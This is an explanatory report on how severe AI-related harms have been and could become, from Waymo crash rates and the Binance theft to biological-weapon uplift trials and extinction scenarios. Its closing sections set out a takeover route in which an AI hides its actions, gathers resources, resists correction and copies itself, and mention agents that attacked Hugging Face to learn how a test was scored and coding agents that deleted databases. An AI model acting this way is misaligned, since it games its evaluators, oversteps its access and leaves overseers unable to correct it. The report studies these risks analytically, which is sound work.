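Forty fewer people die, although driverless cars have killed ten. Some of those ten might have lived if a person had been driving, and the lower total will be little comfort to their families. Extra traffic could also reduce the benefit, but in this example the driverless cars would have to cover five times the distance they took over from people before deaths returned to 100.

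The comparison has to use rates, because a growing fleet will have more crashes even as it gets safer. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault, compared with 3.77 for human-driven vehicles. Over the whole distance:

human drivers: 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023 injury crashes

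Waymo: 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182 injury crashes

That is 841 fewer, a reduction of 82%. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, or 55 fewer.

The figure for human drivers is an estimate. Waymo started with police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the places where it operates. It raised the number of injury crashes because about 32% of them are never reported to the police, then gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo could not adjust for the time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

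Waymo has an interest in the answer, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, used older data covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

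The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS could not do the same calculation for any other company, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo's favourable record therefore does not show that driverless cars in general crash less often.

Neither study can yet show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. American traffic kills roughly one person for every 80 million miles driven, so we would expect about 3.4 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of driving that far with one death or none. City streets are slower than rural roads and probably have fewer deaths per mile, which makes chance harder to rule out. Waymo itself says it has not driven far enough for a statistical comparison of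 deaths alone.

Some critics accept the figures but object to the standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than people is better than nothing but still unacceptable as a standard. The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of state road safety officials makes the opposite complaint, that the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

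In some of its research, Waymo compares its software with a hypothetical driver who is sober and attentive to the hazard. It cannot calculate a real crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Comparing self-driving cars with the average driver is the right way to decide whether a city benefits from allowing them, since average drivers are the ones they replace, but not whether a company has done enough about a fault it already knows about.

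### Closed freeways and stopped school buses

In 2026, a fault of that kind caused Waymo's cars to repeatedly drive into closed roadworks on freeways. In June the company recalled almost its entire fleet after at least 13 such cases, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Miller's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (2026) reports that Waymo also paused its freeway service and prepared a software update.

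The problem came back, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo must prove its cars can handle roadworks and emergency scenes before they return (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

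Two more recalls followed within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic, after cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, while one report said it had already updated the cars for the other fault. The Machine Record puts the number of vehicles covered by the recalls at 3,871, but Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives 4,488. The lower number is close to the size of the June recall and may be out of date.

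Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, so the fault is a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Its potential harm is level 3 because people work on foot in those lanes. The fault does not contradict the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where the company has driven too few miles for a meaningful figure. The data are also limited to cars driving on urban roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

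Crash figures also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped with its warning arms out. A remote assistant in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt from the car, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus during that stop, including an ordinary passenger vehicle right behind the Waymo.

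Waymo's cars share software, so one fault can put thousands of vehicles at risk at once, and one good update can repair them all. By contrast, when a human driver is fined for illegally passing a school bus, only that driver can learn from the fine. The freeway problem recurred after June, which shows that a successful repair isn't guaranteed.

### Cases without a human baseline

No similar comparison is possible for the coding agents, because nobody publishes how many jobs engineers and agents do with access to live data, or how many of those jobs end in a deletion. Human engineers also delete the wrong database now and then. The three deletions described here show only that agents do too, not whether they do so more often.

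For deliberate harm, the baseline is instead what the same attacker could have done without AI. Livelsberger could probably have found his answers with a search engine. The extortionist's case is stronger evidence that AI made a difference, because breaking into 17 organisations, sorting their files and pricing each demand would normally take a team or much more time.

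## Mass casualties and billion-dollar losses

Level 4 on the Delphi scale starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million. In October 2026, thieves using an AI system among other tools caused losses of more than 60 times the financial threshold in a single attack. There is no comparable case for deaths. Most of the evidence on whether AI could help kill hundreds of people comes from laboratory trials, company tests and failures of ordinary machines.

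### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own investigation, which traces the attack back to June:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the hackers knew what he did and who his colleagues were.
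2. In September, a fake company interviewed a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, and gave him a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen passwords to run a script against the service that approves transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and then they moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

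According to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, the FBI blamed the theft on a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it.

The final loss will be smaller than $6.3 billion because other companies froze some of the stolen money. Four days after the theft, Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, put the net loss at about $3.8 billion. Binance later reported that about $2.85 billion was frozen or intercepted, which would leave a net loss of about $3.45 billion. The theft is level 4 by any of these figures. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses, so the company will bear most of the cost.

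### How much AI contributed

Writers disagree about AI's part in the theft. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026) makes the strongest claim in its headline, which blames letting an AI write software from loose instructions ("vibe coding"). The article itself supports a weaker claim. The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. He could have made the same mistake while looking for a tool unrelated to AI.

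Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the only new element was that the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, including the fake recruiter, the malicious file and the reused passwords, and says "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells a product that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has a commercial interest in attacks that start with a fake interview, but his list matches Binance's account.

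Roberts sees a larger role for AI. He concedes that there is no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack, but he thinks its speed and the spread of the money over thousands of wallets suggest that the thieves used AI to improve their methods. This is weak evidence, because an ordinary script can make thousands of transfers without AI. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes the transfers as "seemingly automated". Roberts also wrote the day before Binance published its findings.

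Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said after the theft that AI makes hacking much easier. His words quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) are about hacking in general, although the article presents them as blaming AI for the theft.

An assessor could therefore record malicious misuse at level 4, with high confidence in the amount stolen and low confidence in how much AI mattered. The AI tool helped the hackers reach two computers, but published accounts do not explain what it did there or whether the hackers could have succeeded without it. The theft also far exceeds California's $1 billion figure, but it probably falls outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk because people appear to have directed it throughout.

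### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Evidence that AI is helping attackers is stronger for the many smaller attacks that autumn. On 3 November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping to uncover far more software weaknesses at that point, but that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them.

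Three weeks later, the NCSC reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the advantages that the NCSC sees in this combination over a human attacker without such software: it works faster, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from failed attempts and costs little to run on many targets.

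An attack using AI can now require very little from the attacker. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike, an American security company, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, naming the target and asking it to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a weakness after 90 minutes, according to Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

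None of the weaknesses was new, however, and the NCSC thinks good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools also create a lot of traffic that defenders can spot, although later versions may create less.

Two other governments reported similar trends. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but the regulator's count does not list those cases separately, and publicity may have made companies quicker to report. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's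 *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

None of the three agencies has put a total cost on these attacks. Most of the attacks probably belong at levels 1 to 3, though the total could reach level 4 if an assessor grouped all those that used the same tool. The NCSC described effects ranging from outages to full control of a victim's systems.

Attacks on infrastructure are the most likely route from there to mass casualties, because a long power cut can kill people in hospitals and unheated homes. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's concern grew on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the test contained no planted flaw, so the models had to find a real one.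 This is good evidence of the models' hacking ability, but nobody has yet published a case in which an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure killed large numbers of people.

### Deaths in war

The strongest evidence that AI has contributed to mass deaths comes from its use in war. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham's +972 Magazine article *'Lavender'* reported that the Israeli army had used a system of that name in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources said officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

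If Abraham's sources are right, the deaths easily reach level 4. The case is still a poor guide to advanced AI, because Lavender did one narrow job and people ordered the bombing. It is also hard to classify as malicious misuse, because that depends on whether the strikes were lawful acts of war, as the army would say, or at least some of them were crimes, as its critics would say.

### Help with biological weapons

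Biological weapons worry many AI researchers because AI might supply the expertise that a would-be attacker lacks. Models do very well on written biology tests, sometimes outscoring experts, although answering questions about a laboratory procedure is different from carrying it out.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether that written skill helps beginners in the laboratory. Earlier public studies of hands-on work had involved ten people or fewer, or had covered only short tasks. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to have access to AI models or to the internet only. Both groups attempted a set of laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of making a virus. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and independent judges decided who had succeeded.

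Very few people in either group completed the core tasks:

| | AI group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The difference in the main result could easily have arisen by chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and its members tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

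Only nine people finished, so the trial was also too small to rule out a large effect on the main result. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed it. The result suggests that AI didn't help beginners dramatically, but it doesn't prove that AI gave them no help.

A bigger problem is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. People have also become more practised at using AI. On the other hand, the trial left out steps a real attacker would have to take, such as obtaining dangerous materials without attracting attention. Because the trial tested only beginners, it could not detect whether an AI that does little for a novice might greatly help a trained biologist who is stuck on one step.

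Anthropic judges its own models against two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that its stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

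These judgements are consistent with the trial, because Anthropic was assessing models more than a year newer, and a company that decides on safeguards has good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. They show that a leading developer now relies on access limits and filters rather than on its models being too weak to help. They do not show that anyone has used Claude to make a weapon.

History suggests that money and education aren't enough to make such a weapon work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, and years to prepare, but its biological weapons programme failed, as Danzig and colleagues (2011) describe in *Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed at least 13 people, which is level 3. The programme's failure can be read as reassuring, because even a rich and determined group failed, or as alarming, because a patient expert adviser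 might have solved some of the cult's problems. The published evidence does not settle which reading is right for the models of late 2026.

### Has an AI accident reached level 4?

No published accident with advanced AI has come close to causing mass casualties. Driver-assistance software, which is much narrower, has a longer accident record. In April 2024 the regulator NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. The deaths it identified in those crashes belong at level 3, even when added together.

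Whether AI has caused financial losses on this scale depends on what counts as AI. In 2021 the American property company Zillow was buying and reselling houses, using software that learned from past sales to help price them. It paid too much for thousands of houses, wrote off $304 million in a single quarter and closed the home-buying business, according to its results for that quarter. This was a level 4 accident, and a machine-learning system contributed to it. But the software only estimated prices, and managers had chosen to buy quickly in an unusual market. The Dutch benefits scandal has cost the state billions of euros in compensation, though officials and a harsh repayment law caused much of the harm.

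The outages that worried American policymakers in November 2026 may be a more recent example. Johnson reports that they appeared to result partly from widespread patching of weaknesses that AI had found. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in a month. A company that installs so many changes quickly is more likely to break something. If that is what happened, AI contributed only indirectly, so the outages could be AI incidents under the OECD's definition but not under CSET's. There is no reliable figure for the losses. The break-ins by AI agents during tests were serious, but they did not cause documented losses of this size either.

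No accident with advanced AI is known to have reached level 4. The cases below are large failures of ordinary automation. They did not involve AI, and they are useful only as analogies for how an AI accident might reach that level.

### How a small fault becomes a large loss

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several parts of a system fail together because they share a cause. It usually happens in stages:

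1. A designer or programmer makes an error in something that many machines share, such as a piece of software.
2. Every machine receives a copy of the error. Nothing goes wrong yet, so nobody notices.
3. Some condition that triggers the error reaches many of the machines, often all at once.
4. They fail together. Any backup that uses the same software fails too.
5. Work that would normally move to a neighbouring machine has nowhere to go, and there are too few people to repair everything quickly.

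Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system to schedule patients, and that each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, one hospital fails on an average day:

1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

The chance that ten or more hospitals fail on the same day is about 1 in 10 million. When one fails, other hospitals can take its urgent patients.

Now suppose that all 1,000 hospitals run the same system, and that a fault stops every copy on 1 day in 1,000. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 failures happen on the same day, when no hospital can help its neighbours. An inspector who visited any single hospital would see the same failure rate in both cases.

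Shared faults also make backups much less useful. Reliability engineers often estimate this with the "beta factor", the share of failures that hit both the main system and its backup. If each fails with probability *p*, and β is the beta factor, then:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and no shared faults, both fail 1 time in a million. If just 10% of failures are shared, both fail about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. When a company uses one AI model to check another's work, the two may make the same mistakes if they came from the same training, which makes the check much less useful than it seems.

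### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on computers in many large organisations, sent out a small update to its Windows customers. The update used 21 pieces of information, but the program already on each computer supplied only 20. When the program looked for the 21st, it tried to read memory it shouldn't have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch for months because earlier updates had not made the program look for the 21st item, as the company explained in its *Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

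CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many could not restart properly, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

The insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, leaving out Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. If that estimate is right, the average loss was at least $635 for each computer that crashed:

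$5.4 billion ÷ 8.5 million ≈ $635

The true average must be higher, because the total omits every smaller company and every victim outside the United States. A loss of a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars is level 1, but a simple programming error, with no attacker involved, caused 8.5 million such losses in one morning, and together they reached level 4.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the plane seemed to be climbing too steeply. Each plane had two sensors that measured this, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

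On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157. Each crash was level 4 by itself, and together they killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators also found errors in maintenance and in the crew's response, so MCAS was not the only cause of the first crash.

Unlike the computers that ran CrowdStrike's software, the planes did not fail all at once. Every MAX had the same flaw, but it became dangerous only when a sensor on that plane failed. Regulators therefore had 132 days between the crashes in which to ground the fleet. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, estimated that the flaw could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The US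 House transport committee criticised that decision in its final report in 2020.

### How far the analogies apply to AI

Many businesses now build their products on a handful of AI models, which makes common-mode failure possible. A developer that changes a popular model can change the behaviour of thousands of products on the same day. If hospitals, banks and power companies all used that model for important decisions, a bad change could affect all of them.

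There is reason to expect AI failures to look more like the MAX than the CrowdStrike update. A faulty file causes the same crash on every computer, but a model's mistakes depend on what each user asks, and two copies can answer the same question differently. A flaw would therefore probably show up in scattered cases first. That would give people time to notice it, but each case might also look like an isolated error. Agents that communicate are a possible exception, because one agent's bad decision can influence the others.

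Repair could be easier or harder than it was for CrowdStrike. A developer can often switch customers back to an older model within minutes. But if the older model has the same flaw, the developer can't fix it by deleting a faulty line of code, because the behaviour is spread over billions of numbers learned in training. Retraining takes time and may not work. As far as the public record shows, no one has yet had to retrain a model during an emergency while lives depended on the repair.

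### What stops the harm from growing

Skill, access and, for some weapons, materials limit how much harm an attacker can do. The harm from an accident depends more on how many copies of an AI system share the fault, how fast they act and how long people take to notice. The table gives an example of each limit.

| Limit | Example | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's skill | Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed | A model could act as an expert adviser, though beginners gained little in 2025 |
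| Attacker's access | Binance's attackers needed five months to reach its wallets | Agents find weak points faster, and a company's own AI tools can give a thief another way in |
| Attacker's materials | A biological weapon needs supplies and a place to work | Advice alone does not provide them |
| Accident's reach | CrowdStrike's update crashed 8.5 million computers | Many companies rely on the same few models |
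| Accident's speed | The trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012 | Agents can act faster than staff can check |
| Time to detect an accident | Regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash | AI can watch for faults, but may miss those it shares |

Knight Capital is an exception to the rule about reach. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the firm had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers. That server sent millions of orders into the stock market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The fault had almost no reach, but it acted fast enough to cause a level 4 loss.

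A rough estimate of the harm from an accident is the number of copies that fail, times the damage each does per hour, times the hours until someone stops them. The estimate is too low when the damage continues after the fault is gone, as it did for the computers that staff had to repair by hand.

This arithmetic works less well for attacks, because an attacker reacts. Binance removed the malware by replacing the first engineer's computer, and that would probably have ended the trouble if it had been an accident. Instead, the hackers used what they had learned to choose another victim. Attackers also benefit when people keep quiet. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has a reason not to report it, since he would have to admit he was looking for another job.

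A thief also has to turn what he steals into money he can use, which can limit a theft, as when other companies quickly froze the funds stolen from Binance. An attacker who only wants to destroy doesn't need to do this. In 2017, hackers hid malware called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread around the world and caused about $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate reported in Wired's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018). The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attack used no AI, but it shows that software updates can spread an attack as well as an accident, so an attacker needs access to only one company instead of thousands.

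Biological attacks require skills and materials that are hard to get, and a weapon that does not spread from person to person harms only the people it reaches directly. But a contagious weapon could keep spreading after the attacker stops or is caught, which is why pandemics are among the threats to civilisation as a whole.

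## Global catastrophe and human extinction

The top level of the Delphi scale ranges from a million deaths to human extinction. AI has never caused harm at that level, so the evidence consists of definitions, scenarios and a few attempts to work out what such a disaster would take. Humanity could recover from some of these outcomes but not from others.

### Five outcomes within level 5

| Outcome | Deaths | Could humanity recover? |
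|---|---|---|
| A million deaths | At least 1 million, or 1 person in 8,000 | Yes |
| Global catastrophe | Often a tenth of the world's people, about 800 million | Yes, perhaps over generations |
| Collapse of civilisation | No agreed figure | Uncertain |
| Permanent loss of human control | Possibly none | No |
| Extinction | Everyone, about 8 billion | No |

The death of a tenth of the world's people is a high threshold for a global catastrophe. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) uses a much lower threshold, under which ten million deaths would qualify. American law gives no figure. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in an assessment for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, explain that a 2022 Act covers events that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. They use "existential"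 only for human extinction.

Philosophers use "existential" to cover more than extinction. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. By either definition, a permanent world dictatorship might be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people.

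Bostrom's wording refers to intelligent life from Earth, which someone could argue had survived even if an AI killed the last person and then built a thriving civilisation of machines. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, deliberately writes "humanity" instead, which is closer to what most people mean.

The collapse of civilisation is the hardest outcome to classify. Whether it is existential depends on what the survivors rebuild over the following centuries, so the most accurate label is "collapse, recovery uncertain".

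AI researchers have warned of different outcomes in the table. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if companies build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) without better ways to align it, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He was less definite about deaths, writing that most people "could die", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who give odds of "doom" may mean extinction, collapse or loss of control, so two people's figures are comparable only if they mean the same outcome.

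### Degrees of losing control

The term "loss of control" is just as vague. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to define it in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost.

A scenario can be judged by its severity and its persistence. Severity is how many people it affects, and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves stopping both the AI and whatever it has already started. The second can take much longer. For example, an operator might switch off a faulty grid agent in a minute, while the blackout it started keeps spreading from town to town for hours. Persistence does not include the time it takes to repair the damage.

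The *Playbook* distinguishes three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is easy to contain. Its cost stays below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from an American government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The main example is human extinction.

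Of the 12 concrete scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict and none was a deviation. All four strict scenarios were extinctions. Stix and colleagues conclude that "loss of control" should not cover events such as the Replit agent's deletion of a database. The Hugging Face break-in was probably also a deviation by their standard, since nobody has documented losses close to $1.4 billion.

They plot the scenarios on a chart, with a score for severity and another for persistence. Both scores come from the estimated cost:

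score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about seven points to the score. Extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100. The least costly of the 12 scenarios, at about $30 billion, scores 71, and the $1.4 billion threshold scores 62.

Using two separate measures is a good idea, but the chart does not achieve this. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so they used the same dollar figure for both. The chart therefore cannot show a terrible disaster that ended quickly or a smaller harm that nobody could stop. They also left out scenarios in which people survive but lose control over their future, because the outcome was too uncertain, although these would be among the most persistent harms.

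### What it would take to kill everyone

In 2025, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could cause extinction. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

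Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, it would probably not cause human extinction, because people are too numerous and widely scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all. The war would still be a global catastrophe and might destroy civilisation.

The team could not rule out engineered diseases. The difficulty is again the survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive:

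8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people alive, a disease would have to kill all but about 1 person in 1.6 million. Some communities would also isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the attacker would have to find another way to reach them.

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but an attacker would have to hide a very large industry from international monitoring. The RAND team accepted these gases as a true extinction threat but was unsure what AI would add to it, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames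 to see if AI could wipe out humanity*.

In all three cases, the team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that do the killing
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The survivors might still die out later. The RAND report, as The Sociable quotes it, warns that a small population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An attacker could also combine methods, so that no single method would have to reach everyone.

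Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios "could happen by accident", meaning that something has to aim at extinction. That could be an AI with a goal nobody gave it, and Vermeer accepts that someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four abilities. Extinction that no person wanted would still be an accident, so his claim is mostly compatible with the views of researchers who fear accidental extinction.

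The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that warns about such dangers, makes a better objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had taken control in a similar way, with relatively few deaths, could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

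The bombing alone did not defeat the Netherlands, because German troops had already overrun much of the country. An AI would also need a force of its own, such as robots or people it had paid or deceived. Even so, the objection shows that RAND's analysis applies mainly to the last row of the table. Taking permanent control may be much easier than killing everyone, and RAND did not measure how much easier.

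### The unintended route

In the best-known accidental route to extinction, nobody wishes anyone harm:

1. A developer builds an AI that can plan, do research and influence people much better than its overseers can.
2. The AI's goals differ from what the developer intended, and testing does not reveal this.
3. It gains resources, such as money, computers and access to other systems.
4. It resists correction, for example by hiding what it is doing or copying itself elsewhere.
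5. People can no longer take back control.
6. The AI removes people or displaces them.

Step 2 depends on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone would not make it kind. Steps 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same sub-goals. For example, money and computing power help with almost any project, and an AI cannot finish a project if people switch it off.

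Kasirzadeh illustrates this with two thought experiments. In one, from Bostrom, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people so they can't switch it off, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In the other, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build computers to work on the proof.

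The second experiment is no longer entirely hypothetical. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Claude did not need to take over anything to do it. This is modest evidence against the idea that a hard goal by itself makes an AI dangerous. It is less informative about goals with no natural end, such as making more of something, or about systems that get stuck. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when many of their tasks were impossible.

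That attack included a small version of step 3, since the agents gained access to outside servers to help with their own tasks. But their actions were mostly aimed at finding out how a test was scored, and nothing suggests that they were aimed at lasting independence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, AI would need to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown.

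Step 6 could happen in two ways. The AI might deliberately kill people because they could interfere, which would meet RAND's first requirement even though extinction would only be a means to another goal. Or it might take over so much land and energy that people could not survive, without aiming to kill them. People have wiped out many animal species this way, by turning their habitat into farms. RAND did not analyse this second possibility, so "an objective of causing extinction" may be too strict a requirement.

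RAND's fourth requirement could put a long delay between steps 5 and 6. Data centres need electricity, spare parts and people to fit them. An AI that killed its maintenance workers before robots could replace them would soon stop working, so even a hostile system would have a reason to keep people alive until then. But the delay would help only if people could use it to regain control, which they can no longer do by step 5.

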